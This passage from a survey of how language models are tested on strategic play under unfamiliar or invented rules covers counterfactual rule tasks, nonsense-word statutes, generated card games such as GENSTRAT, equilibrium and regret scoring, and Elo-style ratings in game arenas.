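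Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four, gave a completely correct position in 95.6% of cases after one move and 73.4% after five. It listed every legal move correctly in 83.9% of cases on average, but in only 15% in chess, where a player often has dozens of moves. A model that overlooks legal moves can't consider them, so it may play badly even if it isn't particularly weak at strategy.

The researchers then replaced the names in the rules and repeated the five-move task. Gemini's score fell to 64.3% with random strings of characters, 58.3% with numbered labels such as "term1", and 52.3% with unrelated dictionary words such as "chair" and "forest". The researchers suggest that ordinary words mislead a model because their usual meanings conflict with the rules, while numbered labels are easy to mix up. They call the overall decline mild, but gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 38.9% to between 1.4%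 and 8.3%. The decline also grew with the number of moves. Numbered labels lowered Gemini's score by about 9 points after one move and 18 after ten.

The written rules of one farming game didn't say that a player who buys one kind of goods loses the kind they held before, though a reader would expect this. Gemini could point out the omission when asked, but during the test, it and its smaller version both applied the missing rule. In an invented planning hearing, a model might similarly assume that it has a right of reply because most hearings give one.

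### When one rule changes

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks, both in their usual form and with a condition changed. In the chess task, a model had to say whether a four-move opening was legal. In the changed version, the knights and bishops start on each other's squares. White can then open by moving a knight to g3 but not to f3, which is a common first move in standard chess.

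All four models did substantially worse on the changed tasks, though mostly still better than chance. They did better with changes that had probably appeared in their training data. When adding numbers, for example, they were more accurate in base 8 and base 16, which programmers use, than in base 9 and base 11. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it for bases 9, 11 and 16. Models that did well on the usual version of a task also tended to do well on the changed one, so ordinary tests still give some indication of how well a model will perform under new rules.

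A changed rule can also make the task harder. In the card game SET, players look for three cards on which each feature, such as colour or number of symbols, is either the same on all three or different on all three, so any two cards determine the third. Wu and colleagues changed the rule for number so that exactly two of the three cards must match. Given any two cards, the third can now have either of two numbers, so a player has to look for more than one card. This extra work may explain some of the fall in score.

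In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi found a similar dependence on the familiar version of a game when they tested the small model Qwen3-8B on tic-tac-toe and three variants. Reasoning before moving clearly improved the model's accuracy only in the standard game. In the variants, reasoning had little effect or made the moves worse. Qwen3-8B may have learned lines of reasoning that suit only standard tic-tac-toe, but results from such a small model are weak evidence about larger ones.

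### Statutes made of nonsense words

Lawyers often have to apply a statute they have never read. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested whether GPT-3 could do the same, starting with US tax law, where its best score was 71%. But GPT-3 could identify eight of the nine tax sections from their text alone, so it had evidently seen them before. The researchers therefore wrote a program to generate statutes from nonsense words.

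One of these statutes defines a "rolang" as any "soultratessly" or any "parkinse". Subsection (b) defines a soultratessly as any "oxideney" or any "chastiles", and subsection (c) defines a parkinse as any "portle" or any "frestes". Given that Alexis is a portle, GPT-3 had to say whether subsection (b) applies to her. The correct answer is no, because Alexis is a parkinse under (c) and therefore a rolang under (a), and neither step uses (b). GPT-3 correctly restated what all three subsections define, but answered yes.

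The program sets how many alternatives each definition contains (the width) and how many layers of definitions there are (the depth). A statute of width *w* and depth *d* has 1 + *w* + … + *w*^(*d*−1) definitions, so the one above has three.

| Width | Depth | Definitions | Correct, no examples | Correct, two solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 78% | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 70% | 98% |
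| 4 | 2 | 5 | 69% | 97% |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 75% | 87% |
| 3 | 3 | 13 | 75% | 81% |

Without examples, GPT-3 did almost as well with 13 definitions as with three, which suggests that the length of the chain of definitions wasn't its main problem. In 2,204 of its 2,272 errors, it said that a provision applied when it did not. The correct answer was no for half of the questions, and GPT-3 got about half of those wrong and nearly all the others right. It may have misunderstood what "applicable" meant. Giving it two solved examples mostly fixed this, and its scores then fell as the statutes got deeper.

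The researchers also wrote the same definitions as plain numbered sentences. GPT-3 answered 6,562 of 9,000 questions correctly with the plain sentences and 6,537 with the statute form, so the legal layout made no real difference.

GPT-3 is far behind current models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on rules for a single move suggest that chains of two or three definitions would now be easy, though the two tasks differ. Real statutes also contain exceptions, and exceptions to those exceptions. *DERELAB* (2026) generates nonsense-word problems in which a narrower category can lose a property it would have inherited and a still narrower one can regain it. Both tests measure whether a model can apply rules it has just read, which a player in an invented institution must do before every move, but neither includes choices or opponents.

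### The same payoffs in different stories

*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) tested whether models respond to a game's rules or to the story around it. In each of the four games, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table shows one player's points in each game.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only this player cooperates | Only this player defects | Both defect |
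|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Prisoner's Delight | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The games use the same four payoffs, and swapping two of them turns one game into another. Lorè and Heydari combined each game with five stories: a summit between heads of state, a meeting of two chief executives, a conference on environmental rules, a talk between colleagues competing for promotion, and a chat between friends. Three models each played every combination 300 times.

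GPT-3.5 responded more to the story than to the game. It often defected even in Prisoner's Delight, where cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. GPT-4 responded mainly to the payoffs, but its choices changed with only one of the two swaps. It mostly defected when defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points and mostly cooperated when defecting earned 5, so it treated Snowdrift much like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two copies of GPT-4 that both defect in Snowdrift get 2 points each, and either could get 3 by cooperating instead. LLaMa-2 told the four games apart better than GPT-4 did, but the story influenced it more easily.

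In the story about friends, GPT-4 cooperated almost every time, whichever game it was playing. When asked to explain one of these choices, it wrote that the friendship was worth more than the points. This may be a failure to follow the stated payoffs, but changing the story can also give a player a reason to want something other than points. Testers who use several stories should therefore state in each one that only the points count.

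Testing GPT-4 with a single story would have hidden these differences. A researcher who used only a story about friends would have concluded that it always cooperates, while one about chief executives would have led them to overestimate how closely it follows the payoffs.

### An assembly in which abstentions count as yes

One changed rule can be used in both an exam question and a contest. In the exam question, a bill in a fictional nine-member assembly needs five votes to pass, and abstentions count as yes votes. Three members vote for the bill, four vote against and two abstain. The bill passes with five votes, but under the usual rule it would have only three and fail.

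In the play version, the model leads three supporters of the bill and an opponent leads three members who will always vote no. The other three members are waverers, who will vote no unless persuaded because their voters dislike the bill. A waverer will abstain in return for one favour, such as a committee seat, or openly vote yes in return for four. The model has five favours to give and the opponent has three. The opponent sees the model's offers before making its own, and a waverer returns to voting no only if the opponent offers more than the model did.

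The model needs two of the three waverers. Asking them to vote yes, as it would have to under the usual rule, takes eight favours, and it has only five. If it asks two of them to abstain and offers one three favours and the other two, the opponent offers three to the second and the bill fails. Securing both would take six favours, which is also too many. But if the model offers one favour to each of the three waverers, the opponent has to win back two of them at two favours each. That takes four favours and the opponent has only three, so the bill passes and the model has two favours left.

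A model that asks for yes votes hasn't used the new rule. A model that approaches only two waverers has used it but hasn't allowed for the opponent's reply, although "two" would be the right answer to an exam question about how many waverers it needs.

### Finding out why a score fell

Wu and colleagues used a comprehension check, a much simpler question whose answer depends on the changed rule. In the chess task, they asked where the knights and bishops start. In the assembly, a tester could ask whether a bill passes with four yes votes, four no votes and one abstention.

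The answers help explain a fall in score. Suppose a model wins 75% of games under the usual rule and 60% under the new one, and its answers indicate that it understands the new rule 80% of the time. If it wins at its usual rate when it understands the rule and never wins when it doesn't, it should win 0.8 × 75%, or 60%, of games, so misunderstanding the rule would be enough to explain the whole fall.

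Passing the check doesn't prove that a model will apply the rule during play. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write code that draws objects upside down or on their side, with a line that should move with the picture. GPT-4 sometimes put the line in the right place but left the house or penguin upright.

New rules also take more effort to process. In Rada and Lisý's tests, GPT-5.4 wrote about 800 tokens (words or parts of words) per move in ordinary tic-tac-toe and about 3,600 in the river story. A test harness that cuts off long answers could therefore lower the river story score even if the model can play both versions equally well. To control for reading load, testers can describe the usual rules in the same form and at the same length as the new ones, and allow enough tokens for reasoning in both.

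The control should also require decisions of the same difficulty. In the assembly, the control could use the usual voting rule, with each waverer willing to vote yes in return for one favour. The best play is still to offer one favour to each of the three waverers. A model that wins this version but loses the one with abstentions has trouble with the new rule. If it approaches only two waverers in both versions, the new rule isn't the problem.

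Habit is harder to separate from the rule itself, because the word "abstain" already has a usual meaning. A tester could replace it with an invented word, telling the model that members may vote yes, vote no or "glim", and that a glim counts as yes. If the model plays better with the invented word, the usual meaning of "abstain" was interfering; if it plays just as badly, the problem probably has another cause. The invented word should be easy to tell apart from the others, because numbered labels caused trouble in the General Game Playing tests.

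Even with these controls, the result depends on the story used to present the rules. Testing each set of rules with several stories, as Lorè and Heydari did, shows how much of a drop in performance comes from the rules and how much from the story.

### Analogies and unwritten customs

A model may do well in an invented institution because the institution resembles a real one. Villages that bid for river water, for example, are holding an auction, and a model that notices this can use what it has read about auctions. This is a real ability, since people also understand new institutions by comparing them with old ones, but it becomes a weakness when the comparison no longer holds. A tester can check whether the model handles such cases by making the result depend on a rule that ordinary auctions lack, such as one requiring the highest bidder to supply labour to the lowest.

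Invented institutions also lack the customs that people in real ones learn from experience. In the depot case, the rules let the chair of the planning committee decide whether to admit late evidence. Her unwritten practice is to admit it nearly always from residents and almost never from companies. An experienced local lawyer would know this and plan around it. A model's success in an institution with complete written rules would not show that it could learn such customs.

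Testers can add customs by giving the officials regular habits that the rules don't mention. The model could then discover the chair's habit over several hearings. No training data would contain that habit, so the test would measure how well the model learns from experience.

Real institutions also change their rules when people exploit those rules. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated society that can start with real laws, invented laws or none. Language models play the people, judge their disputes and periodically revise the law in response to their lawsuits. Users can also set the probability that the courts are corrupt. In simulations of labour exploitation, Wang and colleagues report a "cat-and-mouse" pattern like that in real life.

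The system was built to study legal institutions, so it does not measure how skilful the players are. Testers who adapted it to measure skill would need to check the judge's rulings, because a language model that knows real labour law might apply it where the invented law differs, as Gemini applied the missing rule in the farming game. A fixed program would avoid this, but it can judge only actions its designers foresaw. That makes it easier to use in computer-generated games, such as those in GENSTRAT, than in an assembly whose members can promise one another anything.

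## Generated games whose best play is known

A tester can work out the best play for a small invented assembly by hand, but this takes time, and the example may end up in training data once it is public. Generating games by computer avoids both problems. One program produces new games on demand, and another calculates the best play for those that are small enough. Testers can then measure how far a model's moves fall short of the best ones, which they could not do with the tests in finance, law and diplomacy. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to compare twelve language models in more than 40,000 matches.

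### How the generator makes a game

The games are two-player card games with betting. Each player sees only some of the cards, and one player's gain is the other's loss. One of the simplest games of this kind is Kuhn poker, a three-card game from 1950.

The generator starts from a number called a seed, which fixes every random choice. It lays out the phases of the game, such as betting, auctions, simultaneous moves and chances to look at hidden cards. It then adds the deck, the hand sizes, the scoring, and the conditions for moving from one phase to another. Each component has its own text, and the program joins these texts into a rulebook that the model receives in full.

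Many random combinations make poor games, so the program plays each one 2,000 times with random moves. It rejects a game if, for example, players average more than ten moves each or one seat wins more than 65% of the deals that have a winner. Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 passed. Shadarevian and colleagues chose 50 of these for the tournament, picking each to be as different as possible from those already chosen.

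One of the 50 games uses only the tens, jacks, queens and kings of clubs and hearts. Alice and Bob each start with ten chips, put three into the pot and receive three cards. Some hands give a player a secret position and let them see one of the opponent's cards. Alice gets such a position if her cards are all clubs or all hearts. The players then bet any amount up to what they have left.

If play continues to a second round, each player may look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip for it. Both players then draw a card, and a round of one-chip bets follows. Depending on the cards, there may also be a round in which they secretly choose Press, Hold or Bluff, and one in which they can swap random cards. The better hand wins the pot. Each card is worth its rank, from 10 for a ten to 13 for a king, but a hand loses three points for each king and gains three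 for a pair of jacks.

Poker experience is misleading here. A king is worth only 10 points, the same as a ten, and a pair of jacks (25) beats a pair of queens (24). The chance to look at a card before the second round is also a trap, because the deck has two cards left at that point and each player is about to draw one. All eight cards will then be in the two hands, so each player can work out the other's hand by elimination before the next bet. The rulebook doesn't point this out, but a player can deduce it from the rules.

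### Five measures of difficulty

Shadarevian and colleagues describe each game on five scales, or axes.

| Axis | What it measures |
|---|---|
| State space | How many different situations a player can meet |
| Temporal contingency | How much the comparison between a player's options depends on later play and unseen cards |
| Opponent dependence | How much that comparison depends on who the opponent is |
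| Information | How much worse a search program does if it ignores its own cards when planning |
| Precision | How much a player loses by choosing an option close to the best one |

They calculated all five by having simple programs play the games, without using any results from language models, so a game doesn't count as complex just because models played it badly.

The "temporal contingency" measure picks up hidden luck as well as the planning its name suggests. Suppose a player bets on whether a hidden coin shows heads or tails. The player has nothing to plan, but the game gets the highest possible score because the better bet depends entirely on the coin.

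### The tournament

Nine models played in April and May 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash joined in September. Each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats, so that neither gained from a better seat or better cards. The models had no record of earlier deals or of their opponents' identities.

The ratings come from the equation

y = α_i − α_j + ε.

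Here the margin y is the chips model *i* gained minus the chips model *j* gained, so a model that wins three chips from its opponent has a margin of six. The two α terms are the models' strengths, and ε is the part of the margin that strength doesn't explain, such as luck. Shadarevian and colleagues chose the strengths that best fit all the matches, with the constraint that they add up to zero.

| Model | Strength (chips per game) | 95% interval |
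|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
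| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The table predicts that GPT-6 Astra will beat Llama by an average of 3.28 chips (0.72 + 2.56), and the actual average was 3.20. The order of the first four models is uncertain because their intervals overlap. Ranking the models by number of wins would give a somewhat different order (its correlation with this ranking is 0.77), because some models win often but by small amounts.

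Models differed more on complex games. The gap between the best and worst model was 3.3 chips over all 50 games and 5.2 chips on the eight with the highest temporal contingency. Higher stakes may explain some of this increase. On a slightly different set of eight hard games, the gap was 1.7 times as large as over all 50, but 1.35 times as large after adjusting for stakes.

Of the 50 rulebooks, 34 left out or misstated a detail, such as whether a prize involved a random card. When Shadarevian and colleagues replayed some of the matches with corrected rules, no model moved more than one place in the ranking.

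### Play against an equilibrium

Shadarevian and colleagues calculated an equilibrium for 27 of the 50 games and had ten models play against it. The five leading models broke even, with an average loss of 0.004 chips per deal and an interval from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28. The three weakest lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal.

Breaking even shows that a model makes few mistakes that an equilibrium opponent can profit from, but it doesn't show that the model is hard to exploit. In the depot game, when the rival plays its equilibrium strategy, the two studies are equally good for the company. A company that always pays for the noise survey therefore breaks even, but a rival that noticed the habit could exploit it.

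A move's regret is the number of chips it gives up compared with the best available move, assuming both players follow the equilibrium for the rest of the deal. If the best bet would gain two chips on average and the chosen one would gain one and a half, the regret is half a chip. The leading models made moves with zero regret 98% of the time on the easiest third of the games and 93% on the hardest, though only two of the hardest games were small enough to score. For the weakest models, the share fell from 89% to 69%. 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's moves had zero regret.

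Scoring each decision also reveals faults that wins can hide. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) tested three small models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, on five simple games such as Kuhn poker. Measured by regret, the models did clearly better than a player who moves at random in 100 of 180 combinations of model, game, opponent and memory setting, and clearly worse in 39. In some combinations a model made the same move whatever cards or other information it had, although the equilibrium strategy varied its moves. A player with this fault still wins some hands. The fault became less common when the researchers allowed some randomness in the models' answers.

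In some situations, perfect play requires random choices. Shadarevian and colleagues gave each model the same prompt ten times in such situations, and no model mixed its moves in the equilibrium proportions. GPT-6 Astra varied its answer in only 9% of these situations. The researchers estimate that an opponent who knew the models' habits in these situations could gain 0.02 chips per deal against GPT-6 Astra, 0.06 against the leading models on average and 0.13 against the weakest. Failing to randomize therefore loses little in these games, though it can lose ten percentage points in the depot game.

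These gains are not the models' full exploitability, because the estimate assumes perfect play in all other situations. Calculating the full figure requires knowing what a model would do in every situation, including rare ones. According to *StratFormer* (2026), even six-card Leduc poker has 936 situations that a player can tell apart.

Equilibrium play is also a poor guide to beating a weak opponent. In one three-card game, both players know who holds the queen. In equilibrium, the player without the queen always bets with a king and bluffs with a jack nine times out of thirteen. GPT-6 Astra worked this out and bluffed against Llama, but Llama called every time, so it lost six chips on each bluff. A player who knew Llama's habit would not have bluffed. Kingston and colleagues point out that scoring against an equilibrium gives no credit for this kind of adjustment to an opponent.

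### When the model knows its opponent's strategy

Shadarevian and colleagues tested how well models use knowledge of an opponent by replacing the opponent with a fixed program. Three language models wrote these programs for 20 of the games. The player faced the same program on the same deals with and without a complete description of the program's strategy in the prompt.

The description raised the average margin by 0.72 chips per game, with an interval from 0.19 to 1.30. In five of the games, Shadarevian and colleagues could also calculate the best response to each program. In the table below, 0 is the worst possible response and 1 is the best.

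| Model | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Values slightly above 1 are due to chance. The two stronger models played almost perfectly when given a written description of the opponent, so they show almost no belief-action gap here. Llama received the same description but played no better in these five games. Nobody could discover a program's whole strategy within one deal, so the lower scores with hidden strategies are not evidence of poor judgement.

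This result looks much better than the car negotiators', who gained little or nothing from knowing what the other side wanted. But the negotiators knew only the other side's priorities and faced an opponent that reacted to their offers over many turns, while the model here could see the complete, fixed plan each program followed. Older or smaller models may also be worse at this step. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) reports that models often reasoned soundly about a hand and then chose an action that did not follow from that reasoning.

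More reasoning probably helps too. Four models won 0.06 to 0.53 more chips per game at a high reasoning setting than at a low one. Only the largest gain, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, was statistically significant, and it came from just three games.

Shadarevian and colleagues then had a language model rate the written reasoning behind 9,778 moves. In games that scored high on the information axis, models that reasoned more about their own cards tended to win more. In games with high temporal contingency, models that planned further ahead tended to win more. These associations don't show that the reasoning caused the wins, since a model may write more about its cards when it happens to hold decisive ones. They also depend on how the axes are defined. Neither association is significant in an earlier version of *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala, 2026), which used a different set of six axes.

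Reasoning about the opponent did not bring a similar benefit, even in games with high opponent dependence. Knowing the opponent can be useful, since disclosing the program's strategy clearly helped, but a single deal probably reveals too little about an opponent for reasoning to help much. The opponent-dependence axis may also be a poor measure, because it is based on randomly generated opponents, which differ from one another less than real players might.

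### Other kinds of game

Shadarevian and colleagues tested whether the ranking reflects only skill at betting games. They used the same software to build six new games of other kinds and had ten models play them.

| Game | What players do | Correlation with the 50-game ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | Pursue secret aims, steal cards and accuse each other | 0.88 |
| Market Salad | Choose cards from a shared market | 0.66 |
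| Declare Race | Decide when to end the game, possibly by bluffing | 0.84 |
| Board game | Fight over a map they can only partly see | 0.79 |
| Market | Sell competing products over several rounds | 0.78 |
| Negotiation | Agree on a contract with four issues | 0.82 |
| All six combined | | 0.95 |

In the market and the negotiation, the players can gain or lose together, so these games are closer to real institutions than the betting games. Stronger models earned more in the negotiation. With one exception, only the five weaker models accepted a deal worth less to them than walking away.

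Models that are better at everything would also produce correlations like these. Shadarevian and colleagues therefore compared the results with the user-voted ranking on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). For the ten models, LMArena's ranking has a correlation of 0.72 with the 50-game ranking and 0.72 with the results of the six new games. A partial correlation estimates how closely two rankings agree once the effect of a third is removed. Here it is

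(0.95 − 0.72 × 0.72) / (1 − 0.72²) ≈ 0.90.

The 50-game ranking therefore contains a good deal of information about the new games that LMArena scores don't. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first of the ten models on LMArena but fifth on the 50 games, while GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on LMArena and first on the games.

With only ten models, the interval for this figure is wide, from 0.34 to 1.00. The researchers also calculated it after their planned test, which covered three of the six games and gave 0.98.

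So a general ranking is informative but leaves out some of what determines how well a model plays. This doesn't establish a gap between knowledge and strategic competence, because LMArena measures which answers people like, not how much a model knows. Comparing the game results with scores on a question-answer benchmark would test for that gap more directly. Some of what the ranking leaves out may also be the ability to read long rules. The betting rulebooks run from about 8,600 to almost 39,000 characters, and Llama did worse on games with longer ones.

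### Games written by a language model

A language model can also write the games. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o1 to write the rules and code for 1,000 two-player games. Programs then learned each game by playing against copies of themselves. The paper kept a game only if one version of its program beat another more than 80% of the time, and used the losing version as the benchmark's opponent to ensure that a good player could beat it. After this and other checks, 126 games remained in the benchmark, called gg-bench.

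Models that didn't reason before moving, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, won 7% to 10% of their games. The reasoning models o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and o1 won 31% to 36%. In one game, players move pieces along a track and win by reaching the other side's territory or capturing all its pieces. o1 traded pieces with the opponent but left one of its own at the start for the whole game, and the opponent got past o1's undefended back line.

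Differences in the models, games and opponents may explain why these results seem to contradict those of *GENSTRAT*, in which leading models played unfamiliar games almost perfectly. The models in gg-bench are much older. A win rate also depends on the opponent's strength, which Verma and colleagues could have changed by using another version of the program, so it doesn't show how far a model is from perfect play. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes another weakness of fixed opponents, which is that a player can score well by exploiting one opponent's particular mistakes while remaining easy to exploit itself.

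A language model asked to generate games can write rules that no programmer thought to include, but it may also reproduce familiar games. When Verma and colleagues had GPT-4o write 1,000 games, only ten passed the checks, and eight of those were nearly identical to tic-tac-toe. The *GENSTRAT* generator can use only its own components, but it produces games of measurable difficulty, many of them small enough to solve.

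For games too large to solve, a very strong program can stand in for perfect play. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) uses one for full-size two-player poker. The program beat a former champion program by 19.4 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands. Strong human professionals win about five big blinds per 100 hands against their usual opponents.

### What a single deal leaves out

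*GENSTRAT* gives good evidence that leading models can work out how to play well under rules they have not seen before, but little evidence about how they handle the long plans that real institutions require. In the tournament, a model made an average of only 2.4 decisions per deal, whereas the depot company's plan takes months and has to survive an appeal. The rulebooks also list every option, so a model doesn't have to find out which office is responsible or notice that a residents' group has joined the dispute.

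The tournament's models could not learn about an opponent either, because each match was a single deal and they had no memory of earlier ones. This makes hidden strategies harder to exploit, which protects models with predictable habits. GPT-6 Astra, for example, nearly always gives the same answer in situations where perfect play is random. An opponent that kept a record of a hundred matches against it could notice this habit and exploit it, but one that met it only once could not.

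## Models as opponents

In most strategic tests, including the card-game tournament in the last section, a language model plays against a program or another language model, mainly because testing it against people would take too long. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten models play poker in pairs, with 20,000 hands per pair. A person playing 100 hands an hour would need 200 hours to finish one such match.

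The test needed so many hands because luck affects the results. Across 180,000 hands, the best model won 47 big blinds per 100 hands, give or take 7. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of hands. An earlier contest called PokerBattle had about 3,800 hands per model, and with that many the margin would have been about 7 × √(180,000 / 3,800) ≈ 48, more than the model won.

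Experiments are also easier to control with models than with people. Each pair of poker players played the same deals twice with the seats swapped, as in *GENSTRAT*. Unlike a person, who might remember the cards, a model has no memory of them the second time.

### Four kinds of opponent

A fixed program doesn't change how it plays, so testers can use it to compare models that have never played each other. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) included two such programs in a chess tournament with 13 models. One chose legal moves at random. The other, Maia-1100, plays about as well as an average person on the site Lichess. No model beat Maia, and a few finished below the random player, mainly because they forfeited games by writing illegal or unreadable moves.

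Many of these models knew the rules well. When Liu and colleagues named a square and asked for the legal moves of the piece on it, DeepSeek-R1 found 98.4% of them. But when given every legal move to choose from, it picked one of the three best in only 32.7% of positions, compared with 78.3% for Maia and 14.8% for random choice. These results show a clear gap between knowing the rules and playing well, but they cover only models from 2025 or earlier.

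When a model plays a symmetrical game against a copy of itself, each copy wins half the time on average, however well or badly the model plays. Mirror-play therefore can't measure strength, but it can test the rules. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used it for Werewolf, a party game in which two secret werewolves try to eliminate six villagers, who try to identify them and vote them out. One villager, the seer, learns a player's role each night, and another, the doctor, can protect someone. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview played all eight parts, the villagers won 73.4% of games, because the seer could reveal her role at once and rely on the doctor's protection every night. After the researchers banned repeated protection and changed several other rules, the villagers won 56.7%.

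Cross-play, in which different models play each other, exposes each model to more styles of play and produces a ranking. But no opponent targets a particular model's weaknesses unless it can learn about them during the match.

An opponent trained to exploit the model under test does look for them. Testers keep the model unchanged, let a program play against it many times, and reward the program for winning. Suppose the company in the depot game pays for the noise survey 80% of the time, rather than the two thirds that perfect play requires. Its chance of a permit is 68% if the rival attacks noise and 56% if it attacks traffic, compared with 60% under perfect play. A rival can discover this habit by trying both attacks, but it needs about 130 trials of each before the 12-point difference reaches twice its standard error. A program can play those 260 disputes against a language model, whereas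 a real rival might face the same company once a year.

The exploiter's gain is a lower bound on the model's exploitability, since a better exploiter might gain more. None of the studies in this section trained an exploiter, but one used programs that adapt to the player by a fixed rule.

### Fifteen programs that play rock-paper-scissors

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used existing records of 411 people playing rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs. Four models then played against the same programs, 20 times each, in games of 300 rounds.

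Seven of the programs follow a fixed rule 90% of the time. One goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. A player who spots the rule can win at least 90% of rounds. The other eight look for patterns in the player's moves. One counts what the player has chosen after each pair of previous moves and plays whatever beats the most common choice. A player who chooses at random wins a third of rounds against any of the programs.

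Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did, mostly because they found the patterns sooner. By the end of the game, people did about as well as these models against the fixed rules. Neither people nor models beat the most complicated fixed rule much more often than chance. The fourth model, gpt-oss-120B, did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on.

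People and gpt-oss-120B won less than a third of rounds against the two hardest adaptive programs, so they would have done better by choosing at random. The three stronger models won slightly more than a third. They avoided being predictable but hardly exploited the programs' own predictability. A player who kept the same count as the program could predict its next move and beat it nearly every time.

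The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the models received a written record of all previous rounds before every move, while people saw only the latest result and had to remember the rest. The human figures are also averages, and an expert might do much better. Still, the models used the record well enough to find patterns. Wang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 played no better than chance.

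### How a rating works

Testers usually summarise cross-play with ratings such as Elo. If A and B have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, A's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

A player rated 200 points above its opponent is expected to score 76%. After each game, a player's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is the actual score, *E* is the expected score, and *K* controls how much ratings change. If *K* is 20, the stronger player gains about 5 points by winning and loses about 15 by losing. When testers already have all the results, they can instead fit a Bradley–Terry model, choosing the ratings that make every player's predicted total score equal its actual total.

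The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player would leave all the predictions unchanged. *Game Arena* sets its lowest-rated chess player to 0. *ChessArena* uses Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks uncertainty, and starts everyone at 1500. Maia reached 2220 there, but its rating against people on Lichess is about 1600. It plays the same way in both places, but most of its opponents in *ChessArena* were weak. The random player was rated 1524 in *ChessArena*, which would be misleading if compared with a person's Lichess rating.

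### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Ratings also assume that a player who is better against one opponent is better against all. Suppose A bluffs constantly at poker, B bets only with good cards and folds otherwise, and C calls every bet. A beats B, who folds too often. B beats C, who calls even when B has good cards. C beats A by calling the bluffs. If each wins 70% of its matches against the player it beats, all three score 50% overall and have equal ratings.

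Three more players now join the example and play exactly like B, perhaps because they are versions of the same model. Everyone plays everyone else equally often.

| Pool | A's score | B's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Three more like A | 50% | 38% | 62% |
| Three more like B | 62% | 50% | 38% |
| Three more like C | 38% | 62% | 50% |

Any of the three can come first, depending on which other players are in the pool, even if the three play exactly as before. If three more players like B are added, the Bradley–Terry ratings are about +71 for A, 0 for B and −71 for C. These ratings predict that A will beat C in 69% of their matches, but C actually wins 70%.

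Some apparent cycles are due to chance, and this may be true of those in the Qi Town board games. *Game Arena* found no cycles among models across its 31,472 games of Werewolf, but random samples of 1,000 of these games contained about two cycles on average. Testers therefore need many games per pair to tell a real cycle from an accidental one.

### One ranking for each game

*Game Arena* included models from five companies, chosen in February 2026. In chess, each pair played 40 games. The models received the position and the moves so far but no list of legal moves, and a model lost the game if it made four illegal attempts at one move. In poker, the models could see the full history of the current 100-hand match, including the cards their opponent had held, so they had a chance to adapt.

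| Model | Chess (Elo) | Poker (big blinds per 100 hands) | Werewolf (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | −15.2 | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | +5.5 | 124 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | 122 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | 39 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | −19.2 | 50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | 96 |
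| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 | – |

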